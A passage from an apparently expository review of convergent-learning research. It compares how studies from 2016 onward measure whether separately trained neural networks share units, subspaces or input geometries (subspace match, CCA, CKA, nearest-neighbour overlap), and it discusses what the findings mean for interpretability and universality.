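- The matches are approximate, and the response vectors satisfy two conditions. Within each network, the spans of any two groups with no units in common must be at least an angle θ apart. And no unit's distance from the span of any group in the other network, as a fraction of the unit's length, may fall between ε and ε(2/sin θ + 1).

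Trained networks are unlikely to meet the condition on distances. At ε = 0.3, it rules out every distance between 0.3 and 0.9 even at the most favourable angle, 90 degrees. Without this condition, the number of simple matches can be very large. Wang and colleagues constructed a case with n units in each network and as many simple matches as there are ways to choose half of n objects. For 64 units, that is about 1.8 × 10¹⁸. In their experiments, they therefore estimated how large the simple matches are instead of searching for every one. They ran a randomized version of the second algorithm several times from each unit and pooled the results.

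### Low similarity in the middle layers

The experiments used VGG networks and residual networks (ResNets). Most settings used CIFAR-10, which has 10 categories, and one VGG-16 setting used ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, validation accuracy ranged from 91.1% for VGG-11 to 95.3% for ResNet-34. For each setting, Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different random initializations, recorded their activations on the validation images, and averaged the score over all pairs of networks. In convolutional layers, they compared several random samples of positions in the feature maps and averaged the results.

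The score was very low in most convolutional layers and almost zero in the deep networks. It varied little between pairs of networks, so the result doesn't come from a few unusual initializations. Wang and colleagues found this surprising because researchers widely believed that convolutional layers learn to extract specific patterns.

Scores were higher near the input. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the shared data and to the small number of weights in each early filter, and a rough count supports their explanation. The first layer of VGG has 64 filters, each with 27 weights for a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours. Before the cut-off at zero, every unit's response vector is a weighted sum of the same 27 pixel values plus a constant. All 64 response vectors therefore lie in a subspace of at most 28 dimensions, and 64 different filters will almost always span all of it. Without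 the cut-off, the first layers of any two such networks would match perfectly, trained or not. The experiments measured activations after the cut-off, which makes the match imperfect, but similarity could still arise here without any learning.

Scores were also higher near the output in several of the networks. Wang and colleagues argued that two accurate networks must give nearly the same outputs, and that the layers just before the output must then be similar too. The second step is too strong. With 10 categories, the final layer needs only 10 weighted sums, and the units that supply them could differ in every other respect. For example, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, trained a two-layer network on images of handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its hidden activations for 1,024 images, plotted together, looked like a picture of two elephants.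 The adjustment did not change the network's predicted label for any training image.

Braun and colleagues also proved that, in two-layer networks without the cut-off at zero, the solutions with the smallest total squared weights all have the same hidden representation, up to rotation and reflection. The hidden units of any two such solutions therefore span the same subspace. If training favours small weights, shared labels could produce similar layers near the output, but shared labels alone don't guarantee it.

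The VGG-16 networks trained on ImageNet showed no similarity near the output. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the networks' relatively low accuracy. That may be right, but ImageNet also has 100 times as many categories as CIFAR-10, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of accuracy from that of the number of categories.

### Few small matches, and a test with untrained networks

In layers with some similarity, the simple matches show whether small groups of units match or only large ones. In a layer near the output, with ε = 0.152, the maximum match included 118 units of one network, but the simple matches had roughly 85 to 110 units. The layers were similar as wholes, but almost no part of one matched a small part of the other. Small simple matches were also rare near the input, although Li and colleagues had found close one-to-one partners for many first-layer units. Wang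 and colleagues concluded that almost no single unit or small set of units learns the same thing in both networks.

The appendix shows two exceptions from a randomly chosen pair of networks, one small simple match from each of two fully connected layers, with the nine images that most strongly activate each unit. One NIPS reviewer found these pictures compelling. They establish that small matches exist, but two examples aren't enough to judge how much the matched units contribute to a network's answers.

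The same reviewer had asked for a null comparison, since trained networks might match to some degree by chance. In the appendix, Wang and colleagues report that two untrained networks were similar "to some extent", while a trained and an untrained network differed much more. They attribute the similarity to both untrained networks drawing all their weights from the same distribution, which makes some resemblance likely when there are many units. The result makes the modest similarity near the input less impressive, because part of it may exist before training. It also suggests that training caused the low scores in the middle layers by moving the networks apart as each learned to classify the same images.

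That conclusion applies only to similarity as measured by subspace match. In their closing section, Wang and colleagues asked whether the networks really differ or the measure is poor. In *Subspace Match Probably Does Not Accurately Assess the Similarity of Learned Representations*, Johnson (2019) argued that the measure is poor.

### Do different errors mean different representations?

Separately trained networks might be expected to make different mistakes if they learn different things. Hopcroft had already co-authored a paper that exploits such differences, *Snapshot Ensembles* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2017). It builds on ensembling, which averages the predictions of several networks so that errors they don't share partly cancel. Ensembling normally requires training each network separately, but Huang and colleagues obtained several from one training run. They gradually reduced the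 learning rate, which sets the size of gradient descent's steps, until the network settled near a local minimum, and saved its weights. Then they raised the rate abruptly to push the network out of that minimum, and repeated the cycle. With a 100-layer DenseNet and six cycles, the ensemble had an error rate of 3.44% on CIFAR-10, against 3.74% for a single network trained for equally long. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the rates were 17.41% and 19.25%. On ImageNet, the error rate of a 50-layer ResNet fell from 24.01% to 23.33% with two snapshots, but only to 23.96% with three.

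These gains are possible only because the snapshots make partly different errors. Huang and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the snapshots' output probabilities and by blending their weights, but they didn't compare hidden layers. Snapshots are probably more alike than networks from different random initializations. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found in *Deep Ensembles* that networks along a single training run make similar predictions even when their weights are far apart, while different initializations lead to quite different solutions. In a test on CIFAR-100, a snapshot ensemble did only about as well as two separately trained networks averaged together.

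Even large differences in errors wouldn't show that the hidden layers differ, because the later layers can turn the same information into different answers. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, proved that two representations with the same information about the input support equally good predictions on any task determined by that input. But this assumes that the layers reading the representations extract everything useful, which real layers may not do. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) tested whether disagreements come from dissimilar representations. On three measures of overall similarity, the models' representations were more alike for images where their predictions disagreed. A fourth measure, based on which images lie close together, gave slightly lower similarity for those images,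 but the difference was too small to explain the disagreements.

Similar errors are equally weak evidence that two networks have learned the same representation. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) took networks with different training histories and trained them further until their accuracy matched. They disagreed on only about 3% of predictions, yet their hidden layers remained measurably different. *Exploring new ways* (2023) trained networks to learn hidden-layer features that linear regression could not predict from an existing network's features. This made their errors only 3 to 7 percentage points less consistent with the existing network's. The networks in the 2018 study could therefore have made many of the same mistakes despite their near-zero scores.

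## Why the two studies disagree, and what this means for interpretability

Much of the disagreement between the 2016 and 2018 studies comes from their use of different tests. Li and colleagues looked for pairs of units with high correlations, using 0.5 as a modest threshold. Wang and colleagues tested whether one network's units could reconstruct the other's within a tolerance ε. Putting both tests on one scale removes a good part of the conflict, but it doesn't settle which measure of similarity is right or whether single units are worth comparing at all.

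### How close is close enough

Suppose we subtract each unit's mean from its response vector. If two units have a correlation of r, the best multiple of one misses the other by √(1 − r²) of the other's length. Two single units therefore need a correlation of at least 0.87 to match at ε = 0.5, 0.95 at ε = 0.3, and 0.99 at ε = 0.152, the tolerance Wang and colleagues used for one layer near the output. In conv1, where the 2016 networks agreed best, the average pairing had a correlation of 0.70, which is too low to match at any of these tolerances.

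The 2018 test is more lenient because it allows weighted sums, but this might not have helped much. Li and colleagues' mapping layer also used weighted sums, and relative to its baseline error of about 0.5, the best mappings left a typical residual of about 0.57 in conv1 and 0.82 in conv2. Even conv1 would look mediocre by the 2018 standard at ε = 0.5, though a better-trained mapping would probably have done somewhat better.

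Wang and colleagues also did not subtract each unit's mean activation, which makes matching easier. Activations after the cut-off at zero are never negative, so any two response vectors point in broadly similar directions. If each unit's mean equals its standard deviation, a correlation of 0.73 is enough for a match at ε = 0.5.

On the other hand, their test is stricter in requiring each unit to be rebuilt from units that have themselves survived, so one removal can cause others. Li and colleagues never removed a unit for lacking a good partner.

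In both studies, the middle layers are the least alike. The results differ on how common close matches are in the first layers. This difference could come from the tolerance, or from the different architectures and images.

Running both tests on the same networks, over a range of thresholds and with untrained networks for comparison, would settle this. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) did part of this in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. They applied one-to-one matching, much as in the 2016 study, to residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. Two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones, except at the narrowest widths. So the 2016 method gives a result close to the 2018 one when applied to the kind of network used in 2018. However, the scores are averages over all layers, so they could hide good matches near the input.

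### Which measure to trust

When Wang and colleagues questioned their own measure, Maithra Raghu and colleagues had already introduced an alternative, SVCCA, in 2017. It is based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the weighted sum of one layer's units and the weighted sum of another layer's units that correlate most strongly. CCA then finds the most correlated pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Before applying CCA, SVCCA drops the directions in which each layer's activations vary least. It then averages the correlations CCA finds.

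Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, pointed out that a plain average of the correlations gives every direction equal weight. When they compared layers at different points in training, many directions were still changing long after performance had levelled off. These directions were probably noise, and counting them makes networks look less alike than they are. Morcos and colleagues therefore weighted each correlation by how much of the layer's activity its direction accounts for.

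They used this measure to compare two groups of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with the true labels and the other with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize. In the early layers, the networks were as alike in one group as in the other. In later layers, the networks trained on true labels were much more alike than the memorizing networks, though still far from identical. The memorizing networks resembled one another no more than they resembled networks from the other group.

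Morcos and colleagues also found, using CCA, that wider networks were more alike. Brown and colleagues found that one-to-one matching hardly improved with width, even in networks up to 32 times as wide. Perhaps wide networks share more of their subspaces but not more of their units. But some similarity measures rise with width by chance, so the CCA result may be partly an artefact.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, became the most widely used of these measures. Let X and Y be the activation tables of two layers, with a row for each image, a column for each unit, and the column means subtracted. In its simplest form,

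CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every unit of one layer and every unit of the other. The denominator scales the result so that identical layers score 1. Rotating a layer's axes or multiplying all its activations by a constant leaves the score unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others changes it, whereas CCA ignores that too.

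In the small example used earlier to explain the 2018 algorithm, the 2018 score at ε = 0.5 fell from 0.5 to 0 when we replaced network Y's two units with mixtures that spanned the same plane. The same replacement leaves CKA at 0.75 and the average canonical correlation at 0.85 if we don't subtract the means.

Kornblith and colleagues showed that CKA could identify corresponding layers in networks with different initializations and widths, where earlier measures failed. A similarity measure should at least be able to do this, since one that can't tell which layers correspond is unlikely to be informative about how similar they are. But the choice of measure doesn't always matter. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), both SVCCA and CKA grouped networks by architecture.

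No single measure is right for every purpose, because each ignores different things. Model stitching directly tests whether one network's layers can use another network's activations. It feeds the output of one network's early layers into the later layers of another, usually through a small trained connecting layer. If stitching worked at the middle layers where the 2018 scores were near zero, subspace match would fail to capture most of what the later layers need. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi tried such exchanges in 2015 and found early convolutional layers more interchangeable than later ones, according to *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026).

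### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a much bolder claim than either of Hopcroft's papers did. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis is that networks trained on different data, for different goals, and even on different kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) traces the idea to work on convergent learning, including the 2016 study.

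Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, lists three proposed reasons for convergence: training may favour simple solutions, larger networks can reach more of the same solutions, and fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. He also proved that, in two restricted classes of idealized models of an environment, the smallest models that behave almost alike have almost the same structure. This can fail without such restrictions.

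Huh and colleagues' main evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they used a vision model to find the 10 most similar pictures, and a language model to find the 10 captions most similar to its own. The score is the share of entries that the two lists have in common. Better language models scored higher, although nobody had trained them on pictures.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, examined how much of this could be chance. Wide layers get a positive CKA score even when they are unrelated, and the effect grows with the number of units per image. Researchers also tend to report the best score over all pairs of layers, which favours deep models. Gröger and colleagues randomly reassigned captions to pictures, repeated the whole analysis many times, and used a high percentile of the scores as the new zero.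 With this correction, the correlation between CKA and language ability across 204 pairs of models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them.

Koepke and colleagues made the strongest case against the hypothesis by enlarging the collection of pictures and captions. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their 10 nearest neighbours with 1,024 pairs, but only 0.8% with 15 million. Two models may agree on a neighbour in a small collection only because nothing closer is available. With more to choose from, the vision model might find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Models trained on the same kind of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 when compared with each other, so the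 larger collection doesn't make agreement impossible.

The score stayed stable as the collection grew when the number of nearest neighbours was kept at 1% of its size. Koepke and colleagues take this to mean that vision and language models agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer followed the original trend on benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge.

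Two replies followed within months. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) suspected that poor captions had obscured the trend. Across 21 language models, the correlation between general knowledge and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful human descriptions. It was still 0.59 when they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Ability at arithmetic word problems had no significant correlation with agreement. The caption results support the trend, but only for collections of 1,024 pairs, so they don't answer the objection about fine detail.

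Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argued that the studies conflict because their criteria differ in strength. For example, stretching all distances while keeping their order leaves every neighbour list intact but can still lower CKA. They also found that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a trend when it is applied to the best score over all layers. For one family of language models, it changed a correlation with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, the trend kept its direction. They consider global convergence unresolved.

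They also attribute the collapse in Koepke and colleagues' scores at least partly to scale, since a larger collection brings the 10 nearest neighbours closer. That is correct, but it hardly weakens the criticism, because two models that shared one representation would agree even on very close neighbours.

The comparisons within one kind of input matter most for Hopcroft's question. Koepke and colleagues ranked pairs of ImageNet pictures by their distance in each vision model, then compared the rankings. The rank correlation was about 0.95 within a model family and 0.82 between two families. Six language models given captions of pictures from a single category ordered them almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. By this measure, separately trained networks have a lot in common in what they learn.

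None of these results shows that the networks have any units in common. Rotating a layer's axes changes every unit but preserves all distances between inputs. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis could therefore be true even if a given unit in one network had no counterpart in the other.

### Are single units the right things to compare?

Failing to match units would mean little if the units were only an arbitrary set of axes. Brown and colleagues tested whether they are by rotating the axes of a trained network at random, just before the cut-off at zero. They froze the rotated layer, retrained the layers after it, and moved on to the next layer. The later layers could undo the rotation in a network without cut-offs, but here they could not, and accuracy fell about as far as if the frozen layers had kept their random starting weights. A set of axes that matters in this way is called a privileged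 basis.

The experiment shows that the learned axes suit the cut-off, since a rotation changes which information the cut-off discards. It doesn't show that each axis represents something a person could name, or that there is only one good set of axes. The poor matches between separately trained networks suggest that there are many.

These poor matches also limit what we can conclude from Ainsworth and colleagues' success in blending separately trained networks after reordering their units. Blending works better in wide networks, but Brown and colleagues found no comparable improvement in how well the units match. Averaging a trained network with a random one also did less damage in wide networks, so they may tolerate blending mostly because they tolerate noise.

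Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its early layers into a second, froze them, and trained the rest from a new random start. Freezing two blocks of layers made the later units of the two networks match much better. Early layers apparently influence which axes the later ones use, so small differences near the input could explain some of the disagreement deeper in the network.

Some units do recur across networks. In 2023 work cited by Koepke and colleagues, Amil Dravid and colleagues found "Rosetta Neurons", units that represent similar visual concepts in vision models with different architectures, tasks and training data. In language models, the rotation test described earlier showed that individual axes acquire some shared meaning during training. But these findings concern only part of each network.

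Units may also be too coarse. Li and colleagues mentioned detectors that respond to both wheels and faces, and wondered whether such units recur because they are useful. Instead of studying single units, many researchers now use sparse autoencoders to look for features in language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a candidate feature and can involve many units.

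These dictionaries also have a reproducibility problem, which Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in a 2025 paper, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that pairs of autoencoders trained on the same language model from different random starts shared only 1.1 to 3.9 percent of their features, counting unique matches with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Since the language model was the same, the differences came entirely from the autoencoders.

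Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another autoencoder. The stable features accounted for most of the autoencoders' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions, while the unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms. In an artificial example with known features, different autoencoders found the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it up differently. This resembles the 2016 study's claim that networks share subspaces but not the units that span them.

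To find out whether features recur across language models, researchers would have to train several models from different initializations and several autoencoders on each. They would need the match rate between autoencoders trained on the same model as a baseline for the match rate between models. If that baseline were only 3 percent, a 3 percent match rate between models would not be evidence that the models differ.

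### What this means for interpretability

Wang and colleagues asked what their result might mean for interpretability. If every initialization leads to a different representation, "how can we interpret the network?"

One reply is that a network can be explained even if its features are unique to it. Suppose a hospital uses a network to read X-rays, and a researcher finds a unit that responds to a label the scanner prints in the corner. The researcher can cover the label or switch off the unit and see whether the diagnoses change. A network trained from different starting weights might not have such a unit, but that doesn't matter because the hospital doesn't use that network. I think this reply is correct but incomplete.

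It doesn't go far enough for a science of networks in general. When the hospital retrains its network, the researcher may have to start again. What carries over depends on what recurs:

- If single units recur, a label for a unit in one network also fits its counterpart in the next.
- If only subspaces recur, a description of a group of units carries over, but the labels of its members do not.
- If only the distances between inputs recur, researchers have to fit a map between the two activation spaces before they can reuse a finding. Koepke and colleagues cite a 2026 result in which a rotation was enough to map between separately trained models of images and text.

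*Zoom in* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposes three claims as the basis for research on "circuits", the connected groups of features that carry out a computation. The claims are that networks contain meaningful features, that interpretable circuits connect them, and that similar features and circuits appear across models. Olah and colleagues called the third claim universality. Brown and colleagues treat universality and convergent learning as two names for one conjecture, and note that much research on small models relies on it. Researchers study small networks in the hope that their findings will apply to large ones. If universality fails, the first two claims could still hold for each network, but researchers could not build a general catalogue of features.

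The evidence so far supports a weak form of universality. Some units and many relations between inputs recur across networks, but a complete correspondence of units looks unlikely. Similar-looking pictures aren't enough to show that a feature recurs, especially since Hopcroft and his colleagues obtained convincing pictures from untrained networks. A stronger test would be to switch off the supposed counterparts in both networks and check whether the same answers change.

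Brown and colleagues suggest using their freezing method to give different networks a consistent set of axes. This could let a developer keep some interpretations from one version of a model to the next. The method would not test universality, because the networks would not have learned their early layers independently.
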